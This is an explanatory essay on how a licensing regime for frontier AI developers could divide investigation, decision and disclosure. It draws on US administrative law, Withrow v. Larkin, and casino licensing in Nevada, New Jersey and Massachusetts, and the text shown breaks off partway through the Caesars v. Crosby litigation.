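# Licensing frontier AI developers: who investigates, who decides, and what is made public

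## What a licence involves: investigating, deciding and disclosing

Licensing requires a company or person to get the government's permission before starting an activity. Casino owners, doctors and the operators of nuclear plants all need a licence. Some legislators want the same requirement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The authority that grants a licence can also refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. To use these powers, the authority has to investigate the applicant and reach a decision, and it also has to settle how much of what it learned to disclose. Governments have divided these tasks in quite different ways.

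As of late November 2026, no United States statute requires frontier AI developers to hold a licence. A bill that would require them to obtain government authorisation remains in committee, as Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any new AI laws uncertain.

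### Licences, approvals and audits

An authority grants a licence to a company if it judges the company suitable, meaning that its character, finances, associations and competence meet the legal standard. Model approval is permission to release one AI model. A company with honest managers and sound finances may still build a model too dangerous to release, and a harmless model is weak evidence that its maker would report an accident. An audit is an outside examination that ends in a report, and the auditor may have no power to stop anything. American proposals mix these three tools. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to obtain a charter and high-risk systems to get federal approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic relies on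 registered outside evaluators and leaves the decision to halt a model to a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The case for vetting a company in advance is that punishment afterwards may come too late. Cabot, in *Licensing*, a draft chapter on internet gambling, treats a licence as a prediction of how an applicant will behave, which the regulator uses to exclude the unfit before they can do harm. He thinks vetting is most useful where the public is vulnerable, the licence holder occupies a position of trust, or violations are hard to detect. His example is an online poker site where people connected with a former owner kept a way to see other players' cards, which cost those players millions of dollars. But a heavy application process also keeps competitors out, and Cabot expects this to raise prices and reduce innovation.

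### An application from filing to publication

Gambling regulators have run suitability checks for decades, and their procedure is a convenient one to follow from beginning to end.

Licensing starts with the applicant's filing. According to IMGL's *Gaming License Requirements*, a guide from an association of gaming lawyers, gambling regulators want to see the full chain of ownership, the source of the money, past litigation and any dealings with other regulators. Directors, senior executives and larger shareholders (commonly those above five per cent) often have to pass the same scrutiny. The applicant carries the burden of proof, and in Massachusetts the standard is clear and convincing evidence. An authority may keep the bank records and commercial plans in the file confidential while announcing that the application exists.

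The investigator, the office or staff that gathers and tests evidence about the applicant, then checks the filing. In what Cabot calls a full investigation, the staff go back to primary sources. They may re-examine an incident that ended in an acquittal, or calculate a person's wealth from deposits and withdrawals instead of tax returns. A partial investigation may be only a search of police databases, which is cheaper but a poorer basis for predicting conduct. Investigators may promise confidentiality to informants or foreign regulators, so some evidence can stay hidden even from the applicant. In a non-public investigation, a federal agency may also, for good cause, let a witness inspect the transcript of his own testimony without giving him a copy (5 U.S.C. § 555(c)).

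The investigator records the results in an investigative report, which may include a recommendation. A vetting finding is a single conclusion in the report about a company, a person or a system. The report goes to the decision-maker, the body or person that grants, refuses or revokes the licence, or attaches conditions to it. Regimes differ on whether the applicant and the public can see the report. Redaction, the removal of protected passages before release, is a common compromise.

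A hearing comes next if the law provides for one. In a formal federal hearing, the agency must notify the parties of the matters of fact and law at issue. Under section 556(e) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the testimony, exhibits and filed papers form the exclusive record for the decision, so the agency should not rely on evidence outside it. The parties may buy a copy of the record. The agency can handle an application for a first licence largely on paper if this does not prejudice a party.

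The decision-maker then rules and may give reasons, which it can publish without the underlying evidence. If only the outcome is published, how much a reader can infer from it depends on the legal test. Cabot distinguishes fixed criteria, such as South Dakota's ban on people with a felony conviction, from discretionary ones, such as good character. A refusal under the felony rule needs little explanation, but a refusal for lack of good character could mean almost anything. Cabot cites a Supreme Court warning, in a case on admission to the bar, that such a vague test can become a way to deny applicants arbitrarily.

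Confidential material keeps accumulating after a licence is granted, because licence holders submit regular reports, undergo audits and need approval before ownership changes.

### Four ways to divide the work

A legislature can put the investigator and the decision-maker in separate agencies, as New Jersey does for casinos. In 1941 a minority of the US Attorney General's committee on administrative procedure favoured this split for federal regulation generally. One agency would make policy and another would decide cases, on the model of the Internal Revenue Service and the Tax Court.

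In a looser arrangement, such as Nevada's for casinos, a board investigates and makes a recommendation, and a commission decides. The commission may reject the recommendation, but it starts from the board's account of the facts.

Many federal agencies both investigate and decide cases, but they assign the two tasks to different people. Staff who investigated or argued a case may not decide it or privately advise those who do. Lawyers call this rule separation of functions.

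A single body can both investigate and decide. For example, the same members of a state medical board may investigate a doctor, hold the hearing and suspend the doctor's licence.

### The American rule and its exception for first licences

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets general rules for how US federal agencies act. Its rule on separation of functions, now section 554(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, applies only when another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not take part or advise in the decision on it, or on a factually related case, except openly as a witness or counsel. The official who presides at the hearing may not consult anyone on a disputed fact without notifying all parties, and may not work under an investigator or prosecutor. The Act's separate provisions on licences apply even when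 no statute requires such a hearing, as the Department of Justice explained in the *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947).

The rule does not cover applications for initial licences, or cases about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers. It also exempts the agency's own members, so a commissioner may approve an investigation and later vote on its outcome. When an agency's heads have not heard the evidence themselves, the hearing officer normally has to recommend a decision to them. For an initial licence, however, section 557(b) of the U.S. Code lets another responsible employee make the recommendation, or lets the agency issue a tentative decision.

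The exception for initial licences matters here because the first vetting of a company is an application for an initial licence. Shulman (1981), in *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications*, traces the exception to Congress's view that granting a first licence resembled making a general rule, since both concern the future and depend on policy. The classic example is an airline's application for a new route, where the parties may agree on the number of passengers between two cities but disagree about how much competition the agency wants. On that view, decision-makers gain expertise and lose no fairness by talking freely to their staff. Renewals and revocations stayed under the rule because they often involve reviewing past conduct.

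A suitability check fits the analogy badly, since it asks whether particular people have been honest. Shulman reads the exception narrowly, relying on a Senate committee's comment that agencies should not use it in cases that are accusatory in form and involve sharply disputed facts. One of his examples is an applicant facing refusal because it broke the law at a facility it already runs. The statute's text contains no such limit, however, and the congressional committees that proposed reforms in 1980 read the exception literally.

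Agencies have used the exception unevenly. In Shulman's survey, only the Environmental Protection Agency used it fully. From 1979, a neutral panel of experts questioned witnesses on water-pollution permits and then advised the official who presided. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the exception only when nobody contested the application. Congress withdrew the exception from the Federal Communications Commission in 1961. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, declined to use it in 1978, partly because private advice from advocates would look unfair.

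### Withrow v. Larkin

The Act binds only federal agencies. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution forbids a single body from both investigating and deciding.

Duane Larkin, a doctor licensed in Wisconsin, performed abortions in Milwaukee. In 1973 the state's Examining Board, a body of practising physicians, held an investigative hearing into his conduct. The Board closed the hearing to the public and let Larkin and his lawyer attend but not cross-examine witnesses. It then gave notice of an adversarial hearing, at which it would itself decide whether to suspend his licence temporarily on charges that included practising under another name and splitting fees. A federal district court stopped that second hearing, holding that Larkin had a right to an independent and neutral decision-maker and that the Board could not be one when the charges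 came from its own investigation.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice White's opinion starts from a presumption that officials are honest and can judge a case on its facts. A challenger must show that, on a realistic view of human psychology, combining the roles creates too great a risk of actual bias or prejudgment. Exposure to evidence during an investigation is not enough. White compared the Board to a judge who signs an arrest warrant and later presides at the trial. That judge can find probable cause and still acquit, because at trial the judge hears more evidence and decides a different question. The Board could likewise have cleared Larkin after hearing his side.

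The ruling has limits. White accepted that bias is too probable where the decision-maker has money at stake or has suffered personal abuse from a party. He also distinguished the earlier case of *In re Murchison*, in which a judge sat as a one-man grand jury, heard witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. That judge had very likely drawn on impressions that nobody could cross-examine. A court may also still find, on particular facts, that the risk of unfairness is intolerable. The Board had already separated some of the work. By its own account, an employee had gathered the evidence and an assistant attorney general had presented it. White thought this reduced the risk, though his decision did not depend on it. After losing in the district court, the Board assigned each new case to a single member for investigation and kept the other members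 out of the inquiry.

Lawyers have accepted for decades, largely because of *Withrow*, that a federal agency may investigate, charge and judge without violating due process, as *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. This is a constitutional minimum, and legislatures can choose how far to separate these functions. In *Withrow*, Justice White called the issue substantial and observed that Congress had addressed it in several ways, from complete separation to virtually none.

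### Arguments for and against a split

The oldest argument for separating investigators from decision-makers is that people who have investigated a case may prejudge it. A 1945 Senate report, reproduced by the Department of Justice (2014), quotes an earlier presidential committee's complaint that when a commission acts as both prosecutor and judge, people suspect its rulings merely rationalise its own preliminary findings. That committee wanted completely separate personnel for the two roles. Members of the Attorney General's committee of 1941 agreed about the danger, though they disagreed about the remedy. In a passage Shulman quotes, the committee warned that investigators who join the deliberations are likely to introduce facts that nobody tested at the hearing, and that a man who has "buried himself on one side of an issue" cannot judge it dispassionately.

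Another reason to have one body investigate and another decide is capture, the tendency of regulators to adopt the outlook of the firms they regulate. Staff who spend months negotiating with a company over its records may come to treat the application as their own project. Shulman notes that opponents of a licence are understandably alarmed when staff who promoted the application then advise the decision-makers in private. People who have not worked with the applicant have less to defend and can review the findings afresh. This protects only partially against capture, because a company with enough influence can put pressure on both bodies.

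The 1941 majority objected that complete separation would duplicate effort, and thought it fair enough to separate investigators from decision-makers within one agency. A further stage also takes time, at the applicant's expense. And it can be unclear who is responsible for a bad decision, because the investigators can say that they only reported and the commissioners can say that they relied on the report.

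Separation can also leave decision-makers ignorant. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted unnecessarily strict rules against private communication to protect their impartiality. A separate inquiry, the Rogovin report, concluded that the rules isolated them from the employees who knew most about safety questions in licensing cases. Shulman, who relates both criticisms, wrote while on leave at that agency. Both criticisms concern separation within one agency. Using two agencies would presumably make the problem worse, since a commission with no investigators of its own cannot easily tell what the investigators missed or left out. It can send questions back or hire a few analysts, but then some of the duplication returns.

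### Independence of the decision and secrecy of the file

Separating the investigator from the decision-maker affects who can influence the decision-maker, but it does not determine who can read the evidence and findings. A commission wholly separate from its investigators may decide on a file that no outsider ever sees, while a single body that investigates and decides could publish its whole file.

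A licensing authority can disclose an investigation to the applicant without making it public. The Wisconsin Board closed its investigative hearing to the public but let Larkin attend, and the U.S. Supreme Court counted his lawyer's presence in the Board's favour. An applicant who reads the investigation report before the decision can correct a mistaken identity or explain a suspicious payment, even if the report is never published. The public needs disclosure to judge whether the authority holds a large company and its small rival to the same standard.

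Secrecy damages the decision itself when the decision-maker relies on private knowledge that the applicant cannot test, as the judge in *Murchison* very likely did. Putting the investigators in another agency does not fix this if they send the decision-maker a confidential report that the applicant never sees.

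## Nevada and New Jersey casinos: one body investigates, another decides

Nevada and New Jersey each license casinos through two bodies, one that investigates the applicant and one that decides. Both legislatures wanted to keep criminals out of the business, and both states keep most of the investigators' findings confidential. The states differ in how freely the decision-makers can depart from the investigators' advice. In 2011, New Jersey handed many of the decisions to its investigators.

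### Nevada's Board and Commission

The Nevada Legislature created the Gaming Control Board in 1955, inside the state's tax commission, to rid gambling of "undesirable elements". It added the Nevada Gaming Commission in 1959. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Informational Report* (2026), the Board has three full-time members and 400 budgeted full-time positions, while the Commission has five part-time members. The governor appoints the members of both bodies to four-year terms. While serving, they may not hold elective office or have a direct financial interest in gambling.

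Under section 463.1405 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the Board must investigate each applicant's qualifications before the Commission grants a licence, and must monitor licence holders afterwards. It can recommend a refusal, a condition, a fine or a revocation for any cause it considers reasonable. The Commission has equally broad discretion and makes the final decision. In disciplinary cases, the Board acts as prosecutor and the Commission as judge.

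The Board and the Commission are far from fully separate. The Board's Administration Division prepares the Commission's budget and provides its administrative services, and the Board's legal researchers help both bodies draft regulations. The two also share an executive secretary, whom the Board appoints with the Commission's approval.

The two bodies can also communicate easily. Board members may attend the Commission's meetings and answer questions there, according to a notice on a Nevada Gaming Commission agenda (2024). The federal rule on separation of functions allows similar open participation, but Nevada's commissioners may also inspect the Board's files at any time, so they can learn things about an applicant that nobody mentions at the meeting.

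### Overriding the Board's recommendation

An application goes to the Board first. The Board can recommend approving it, refusing it, or approving it for a limited time or with conditions, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Nevada Gaming Commission Provides More Flexibility in Considering Gaming Applicants*. If the Board recommends refusal, section 463.210 requires it to file written reasons with the Commission.

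The Commission's voting rule depends on what the Board recommended. Section 463.220 requires a unanimous vote of the members present to license an applicant whom the Board opposed, so a single commissioner can uphold the Board's objection. If the Board recommended approval, the Commission does not need a unanimous vote to refuse. It may order more investigation, hold its own hearings and refuse the licence for any cause it deems reasonable. It is therefore easier for the Commission to be stricter than the Board than to be more lenient. That makes sense if licensing a criminal does more damage than turning away an honest applicant, but it also means that one mistaken commissioner can keep out an honest applicant whom the Board opposed.

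After an adverse recommendation, the Commission can also deny the application, send it back to the Board for more work, or "reject" it. A rejection ends the application without a formal denial or any finding on the applicant's suitability. This matters to a company that operates in several places, since other regulators will ask about its record. The option to reject appears to date from a 2017 amendment, which Greenberg Traurig describes as widening the Commission's choices.

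A tie vote at the Board does not count as a recommendation of refusal, so if one of the three members is absent and the other two disagree, the unanimity rule does not apply.

The Commission cannot block an application by delaying. If it wants more investigation or a hearing, it must tell the applicant within 30 days of receiving the Board's recommendation, and it must take final action within 120 days. If it misses that deadline, the law treats the applicant as approved. The Commission must issue a written decision when it denies an application, but Section 463.220 does not require one when it grants an application, even over the Board's objection. The public may therefore get no written explanation of why the Commission disagreed with its investigators.

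### Who pays for the investigation

An applicant for a full casino licence pays a non-refundable $1,000 fee and the entire cost of the investigation. The Nevada Gaming Control Board charges for its agents' hours, including travel time, and for their transport, food and lodging. It collects the estimated total as a deposit before the work begins, according to its *Application and Investigative Fee Schedule* (2026). Small operators pay fixed amounts instead. A company with one individual to vet, applying to run no more than 15 slot machines, pays a $1,000 application fee and $3,000 for the investigation.

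Under section 463.331, the payments go into an Investigative Fund, and the Board determines what each applicant owes. Investigators can trace money overseas without asking the legislature for a larger budget. The applicant pays but does not choose the investigators, so it has less leverage over them than a company has over an auditor it hires and can replace. But the Board has little financial reason to end an investigation. An open-ended bill is hardest on applicants with little capital, which adds to the barrier to competition that Cabot describes.

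### What Nevada keeps confidential

Nevada holds its licensing meetings in public but keeps the supporting evidence confidential. Board meetings are open, except for investigative hearings, which the Board may hold in private. One Board member or an appointed examiner can conduct such a hearing without notice (section 463.110). The state's open-meeting rule also does not apply when the Board considers whether a licence holder broke gambling law and whether to file a complaint (section 463.3105).

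Anyone may inspect the records of regular and special meetings, the Board's file of applications and its record of the action taken on each one. Section 463.120 makes most of the supporting material confidential, including information about an applicant's finances, criminal record and background, anything that informers or other government agencies supplied in confidence, and anything the staff prepared or obtained in an audit or investigation.

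The protection is strongest for licence applications. Regulators can generally reveal confidential information when administering the gambling laws requires it or a court orders it. But material that the staff prepared or obtained for an application is also "absolutely privileged". The Board or Commission must specifically authorise its disclosure and waive the privilege before it can be released. The subsection that creates this privilege contains no exception for court orders. The two bodies may still share the material with any federal, state or local agency in the United States and with foreign governments.

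The applicant has its own privilege over information it gives the regulators. It can refuse to disclose that information elsewhere and can stop others from disclosing it, even after regulators have exchanged it. Under section 463.3407, nobody can sue an applicant for defamation over what it told the regulators, and documents covered by lawyer-client privilege stay privileged after the applicant hands them over. The regulators can release those documents only with the applicant's written consent, or under a court order after the applicant has had notice.

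These rules encourage applicants to be candid. They expressly protect a company's critical assessments of its own compliance. A company that expected such an assessment to reach people suing it would write a blander one, or none at all. But the same rules stop outsiders from finding out whether the Board overlooked something in the file. WBUR (2019) reported that a Nevada judge in a case about Wynn Resorts said the state's disclosure laws appeared stricter than those of Massachusetts.

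The file stays closed during a public hearing, so the public learns only what the commissioners, the applicant and the lawyers say aloud. What is said can embarrass the applicant. A Nevada Gaming Commission regulation requires every applicant to accept the risk of bad publicity, criticism and financial loss, and to waive any claim for damages.

### New Jersey's Division and Commission

New Jersey separated the two bodies more fully. The Division of Gaming Enforcement investigates, and the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2019) make the state's Attorney General responsible for how the Division uses its powers. The New Jersey Casino Control Act places the Casino Control Commission "in, but not of" the Department of the Treasury. In New Jersey law, this phrase normally means that a body belongs to a department for administrative purposes but is not under its control. Therefore, only the investigators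 report to the Attorney General.

The Division can also oppose an applicant before the Commission as an equal party to the case. In Nevada, a recommendation from the Board changes the number of votes the applicant needs, whereas the New Jersey Division has to persuade the commissioners. Section 5:12-80 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes still requires the applicant to prove its qualifications by clear and convincing evidence, as Massachusetts does.

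Governor Chris Christie signed a law on February 1, 2011, that moved much of the Casino Control Commission's work to the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement. The Division completed the transition on May 1 and took over the day-to-day regulation of Atlantic City's casinos. The blog post *Inside the NJ casino overhaul* (2011) noted that the bill replaced "commission" with "division" almost throughout the state's casino law.

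*New Jersey's Bill S-12 Redesigns the Regulatory System for the Gaming Industry* (2011), by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the main changes. The Division gained the main power to write regulations, except on the Commission's hearings. It can start proceedings against licence holders, decide them and impose the penalties. It also grants, refuses and revokes the licences of companies that supply gambling equipment and related services. The law lets the Division contract out background checks to a private firm chosen under public bidding rules.

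The Commission still decides whether to grant a first casino licence, after a hearing. BillTrack50's summary of the bill (2011) lists reports and recommendations to the Commission among the Division's duties. Once licensed, a casino must show the Division at least every five years that it still qualifies. If the Division finds nothing wrong, it issues a report and the licence continues. The Commission holds a hearing only if the Division reports a problem.

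As a result, New Jersey now has two bodies for a casino's first licence and one for most of what follows. This matters most at the five-year review. The Commission can correct the Division for raising a weak objection, but has no occasion to step in when the Division fails to raise a strong one. In Nevada, every new application reaches the Commission, whatever the Board recommends.

The New Jersey Legislature gave mostly economic reasons for the reform. In *Chapter 19*, the act's official text, the legislators found that the casino industry was at a critical point and its regulation outdated. They wanted to save money that would be better spent on marketing and infrastructure, and to attract companies that already held licences in other states. They said that regulation should stay strict, and their findings do not criticise any licensing decision made under the two-body system. A later law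 cut the Commission from five members to three. The reform is evidence that two bodies cost money and slow an industry down, at least in the view of legislators worried about competition, but it is not evidence that the second body made decisions worse.

### What New Jersey keeps confidential

New Jersey protects an applicant's personal background more strictly than a casino's business information. Under section 5:12-74.1 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, regulators may release confidential information about internal controls, earnings and revenue if administering the law requires it, under a court order, or, with the Attorney General's approval, to a law enforcement agency. They may release information about an applicant's criminal record, family and background only in the last two cases.

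Read literally, this would make it difficult to hold a hearing on someone's character, because the regulators could hardly discuss the person's past. But section 13:69-4.8 of the New Jersey Administrative Code, one of the Division's regulations, lets the Division release any confidential information when the administration of the law requires it. The Division may also return information to the applicant who supplied it. Under its own rule, the New Jersey Casino Control Commission presumes that background information is confidential and releases it only under set procedures. So an applicant cannot tell from the statute alone how much of its past will come out at a hearing.

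New Jersey publishes more about casinos' finances than Nevada does. It releases each casino's gambling revenue, the gambling taxes it paid, the customer cheques it could not collect, and its quarterly and annual financial statements. Nevada keeps the finances of individual licence holders confidential and gives its legislators totals by type of licence and by area. New Jersey residents can therefore follow a casino's solvency fairly closely, though they will learn little about whether its owners are honest.

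### Resorts International, Hilton and MGM

The New Jersey Commission overruled its investigators in its first major case. Resorts International had opened Atlantic City's first casino in 1978 on a temporary permit. The Division opposed a permanent licence, largely because of the company's past dealings in the Bahamas. The Commission held hearings and granted the licence in 1979. The commissioners may have found the company's answers convincing, or they may have been swayed by the fact that a refusal would have been very costly, since Resorts was then the only casino open in a city that the state had legalised gambling to revive.

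In 1985 the Commission refused a licence to Hilton Hotels, mainly over the company's long association with Sidney Korshak, a lawyer with reputed ties to organised crime. Hilton was a famous and powerful company that had already built its Atlantic City hotel, so the refusal suggests that the Commission was independent of the industry. It would also show independence from the investigators only if the Division had supported the application.

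MGM Mirage owned half of the Borgata casino in Atlantic City and had a joint venture in Macau with Pansy Ho, the daughter of the casino magnate Stanley Ho. In May 2009 the Division sent the Commission a confidential report that recommended finding Ms Ho unsuitable. MGM disclosed the recommendation in its securities filings. It also disclosed that the Division wanted MGM to end the partnership and considered its checks on partners deficient. MGM said the report itself was confidential under New Jersey law.

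So for most of a year, investors could read the company's summary of the Division's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. In March 2010 MGM agreed to give up its share of the Borgata instead of contesting the findings, and the report became public. It described alleged links between Stanley Ho and organised crime, which he had always denied. Because of the settlement, the Commission never ruled on whether the Division was right about his daughter. Nevada's regulators knew of the same partnership and let MGM keep its licences there.

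The MGM case shows a weakness in keeping an adverse report confidential until the decision. A listed company has to tell investors about a serious threat to its business, so the report is unlikely to stay secret. The company then writes the first public account of the findings against it. Publishing the report earlier would have let investors judge the evidence themselves, but it would have spread allegations about two people who had not yet had a hearing.

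### The licence for Maurice Wooden

In May 2025 the Nevada Commission considered a licence for Maurice Wooden, the president of the Fontainebleau casino in Las Vegas. The Board had recommended an unlimited licence two weeks earlier. The commissioners' papers mentioned an ongoing Board investigation into whether Fontainebleau had broken rules against money laundering. The Nevada Independent reported in *Money laundering investigation into Fontainebleau revealed as president seeks gaming license* that the mention was included by mistake.

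The investigation had grown out of a routine audit. A Fontainebleau executive told the commissioners that Board auditors had picked five of the casino's credit accounts at random and had questions about three, according to KTNV's *Fontainebleau executive's past at Wynn Resorts concerns Nevada gaming regulators* (2025). She said the Board had since looked closely at one of the accounts and found that the casino had followed the proper steps. The commissioners said that in one instance the casino's owners had overruled managers who refused a customer credit. Wooden, who was not an owner, said he knew nothing about the matters they were raising.

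The Board's chairman, Kirk Hendrick, interrupted the questioning and called the investigation "confidential by law", the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Strip casino under investigation after an audit discovered an unusual credit approval* (2025). He did not object to the commissioners having the material, but he said the Board should have marked it confidential. Wooden's lawyer, Dan Reaser, complained that the Board's agents had never raised the subject with Wooden during the investigation, so he had been unable to respond until that day.

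Commissioner Brian Krolicki said he and his colleagues could not "unknow" the information. Some commissioners considered voting against the licence. Reaser proposed a term of two or three years while the Board finished its work, and the Commission voted unanimously for two years. Wooden must apply again in 2027.

The shorter term was due partly to the investigation and partly to Wooden's time as president of Wynn Las Vegas, from 2005 to 2018. The commissioners questioned him about what he knew of the sexual misconduct allegations against Steve Wynn, which Wynn denies. The Commission's chair, Jennifer Togliatti, said the commissioners would not have been having the conversation if Wooden had not held that job. She described the decision as a judgment based on all the circumstances.

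Still, the Commission gave weight to an unfinished audit of the company, which had not changed the Board's recommendation. The Board may have reasoned that the audit was little evidence about Wooden himself. The commissioners thought that a casino's president should answer for how it gives credit, and their different judgment changed the outcome.

But the commissioners could raise the matter openly only because of a clerical mistake. If the Board had labelled the page correctly, they would have had to either ignore a relevant fact or hold it against Wooden without telling him. The mistake gave him a chance to answer, though with no time to prepare. It also exposed Fontainebleau to suspicion, even though the Commission was not deciding anything about the company that day. In *After confidential disclosure, Strip casinos get an opportunity for a genuine reset*, a columnist for The Nevada Independent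 hoped that the Commission had disclosed the investigation on purpose, but admitted that he had no proof. The commissioners' right to inspect the Board's files partly protects against omissions, but they have to suspect that something is missing before they look for it.

### What disagreement can show

A commission's frequent departure from its investigators' advice does not prove that it is independent. In the cases above, the Resorts decision might reflect a careful hearing or the cost of closing a casino, and the Wooden decision depended on a misplaced document. Frequent disagreement could also mean that the investigators do bad work or that the commissioners apply a looser standard.

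Agreement between the two bodies is equally hard to interpret. A commission may accept nearly every recommendation because its investigators are thorough, or because its part-time members can't check their work. Nevada's unanimity rule deliberately makes it rare for the Commission to license someone the Board opposed, so a low number of such licences would be weak evidence that the Commission defers to the Board. Investigators may also write their recommendations with the commissioners' likely reaction in mind, in which case the commission influences decisions even when there is no visible dispute.

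The reasons for each decision would be better evidence. If the commissioners explain which finding they rejected and what they heard at the hearing that changed their minds, a reader can judge whether their review added anything. Nevada's statute requires a written explanation only for denials. The regulators could also record how often the commissioners' questions uncovered a fact the investigators had missed, or how often a case sent back for more work returned with a different recommendation.

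The later record of licence holders would help too. If companies licensed over the investigators' objections went on to break the rules much more often than others, the commissioners' overrides were probably mistakes. However, there would be few such cases, and nobody can observe how a refused applicant would have behaved. The MGM case partly gets around the second problem, because Nevada accepted a partnership that New Jersey's investigators opposed. But the two states may have had different evidence and standards, so a clean record in Nevada would not prove New Jersey's Division wrong.

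A more direct test would give closed files to experienced commissioners from elsewhere, with the investigators' recommendation removed from half the files. If the reviewers refused the same applicants with or without the recommendation, they would be judging the evidence for themselves. The second body would be adding little if their answers followed the recommendation whenever they could see it. Researchers could not run this test from either state's public record, because the files remain confidential after the decision. A state auditor with access to the files could run it and publish the totals without naming any applicant.

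## Massachusetts casinos: investigators inside the deciding commission

Massachusetts legalised casinos in 2011 and put the investigators and the decision-makers in one agency, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission. Its five members decide who gets a licence, and its Investigations and Enforcement Bureau vets the applicants. The Commission has published investigative reports of a kind that Nevada keeps confidential. Two of these reports, on Caesars Entertainment and Wynn Resorts, became the subject of lawsuits.

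### The Bureau and the commissioners

Section 6 of the state's casino law, Chapter 23K of the General Laws (Massachusetts Legislature, *Investigations and enforcement bureau*), makes the Investigations and Enforcement Bureau a law enforcement agency that works with the state police and can exchange intelligence with the FBI and foreign regulators. It also places the Bureau's head under the "direction, control and supervision" of the chair of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, so the chair helps decide cases that the chair's own subordinates have investigated. When the Commission was choosing a new Bureau director in 2024, chair Cathy Judd-Stein noted that the director would report directly to her, according to the Commission's minutes (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, 2024).

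The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 105.00*, a regulation on the Bureau's powers, lets the chair delegate this supervision to the agency's executive director. It also lets the Commission hire private investigators to help with background checks. These investigators report to the Bureau's head, but the Commission can end their contracts without giving a reason.

In a contested case, the commissioners are supposed to stay out of the investigation. Gayle Cameron, then the interim chair, said in 2018 that she and her colleagues sat as judges and must not see investigative material before the hearing, according to New England Public Media's *Interim Massachusetts Gaming Commission Chair Addresses Wynn Suit* (2018). At the hearing, they could question both the Bureau and the company. Earlier that year, a senior Bureau official had said the Bureau would not give commissioners or the public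 details of the case while it was investigating, according to GGRAsia's *Wynn investigation a priority* (2018).

This separation depends partly on the officials' restraint. The state's general hearing rules, *Miscellaneous Provisions Applicable to All Adjudicatory Proceedings* (Massachusetts Executive Office for Administration and Finance), forbid decision-makers to discuss the merits of a case privately with interested people "outside the Agency". The Bureau is inside the agency, so the ban does not clearly cover it. The rules do bar presiding officers from cases in which they are biased or personally involved.

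### The burden of proof before and after licensing

An applicant must prove its suitability by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than showing that it is probably honest. Section 13, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Establishment of qualification for licensure by clear and convincing evidence*, applies the same standard to everyone else the Commission requires to qualify. These people and companies, called qualifiers, may include the applicant's executives, its parent company and the business that will run its casino.

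Section 12, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Investigation into suitability of applicant for gaming license*, gives the Bureau two duties. If the Bureau determines that an applicant has failed to establish its own integrity, or that of a close associate or a source of finance, it must stop investigating and recommend that the Commission deny the application. If it finds the applicant suitable, it must recommend that the Commission review the whole application. An adverse report may therefore leave much of the application unexamined.

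Once a company holds a licence, the burden of proof shifts to the Bureau. A January 2020 version of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's hearing rules, *205 CMR 101.00*, requires the Bureau to show "by substantial evidence" that clear and convincing evidence of the company's suitability is lacking. This is not a heavy burden, because Massachusetts law defines substantial evidence as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. Still, if neither side produces much evidence, a licence holder keeps its licence, while an applicant loses. A licence holder can also ask a state court to review a decision that it is no longer suitable, but a rejected applicant has no right to further review.

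### Caesars withdraws

In 2013 Caesars was the proposed operator of a casino at Suffolk Downs, a racecourse in East Boston and Revere. The racecourse's owner was the applicant and Caesars was a qualifier. The Bureau recommended that the Commission find that Caesars had not proved its suitability, and the Bureau's report became public.

The Bureau gave four reasons, which Souter (2015) summarised in a federal appeals court opinion, *Caesars Massachusetts Management Company, LLC v. Crosby*. A Caesars subsidiary had a licensing agreement with a hotel group, and one of the group's owners had alleged ties to Russian organised crime. Caesars had hired the former chief executive of two internet gambling companies that had made non-prosecution agreements with federal prosecutors. A former high-stakes gambler had sued Caesars, alleging that it encouraged him to gamble while drunk. Caesars' monthly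 debt payments also exceeded its cash flow.

A ruling against Caesars would almost certainly have doomed the racecourse's application, so the owner asked Caesars to withdraw, and it did. The owner then partnered with another casino company, Mohegan Sun, as CommonWealth Beacon reported.

The Commission never ruled on Caesars. Because the report was public, Caesars could not keep the findings secret by withdrawing, but its withdrawal left the accusation against it unresolved. A hearing could have tested whether the hotel owner's alleged ties were real and how much Caesars knew about them. The finding about debt needed less testing, and Caesars' largest subsidiary filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2015.

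In December 2013 Caesars (2013) sued the Commission's chairman, Stephen Crosby, and the Bureau's director, Karen Wells, claiming harm to its reputation and business. Wynn Resorts wanted to build a rival casino in nearby Everett, and one of the landowners there was an old acquaintance of Crosby's who had once invested in one of his businesses. Caesars alleged that Crosby had steered the Bureau in Wynn's favour. For example, it said the Bureau had held the hotel group's connections against Caesars but overlooked a suspect connection of Wynn's in Macau. Crosby had disclosed the friendship and withdrawn from the decision on that region's licence, and he has always denied bias. But the law put the Bureau under his supervision, which made the accusation easier to believe.

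### Caesars v. Crosby

The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit dismissed the case in February 2015 without deciding whether the allegations were true. David Souter, the retired Supreme Court justice who wrote the opinion, assumed they were, as a court does at this stage, and considered whether they would entitle Caesars to any remedy.

The US Constitution forbids states from taking property without due process of law, so Caesars had to identify property it had lost. State law determines what counts as property. Caesars argued first that applying for a licence created an implied contract, in which the state promised to treat it fairly. The district court had accepted this argument but dismissed the claims because the officials were immune. While the appeal was pending, Massachusetts's highest court held in *Abdow v. Attorney General* (2014) that neither a casino licence nor an application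 for one is property.

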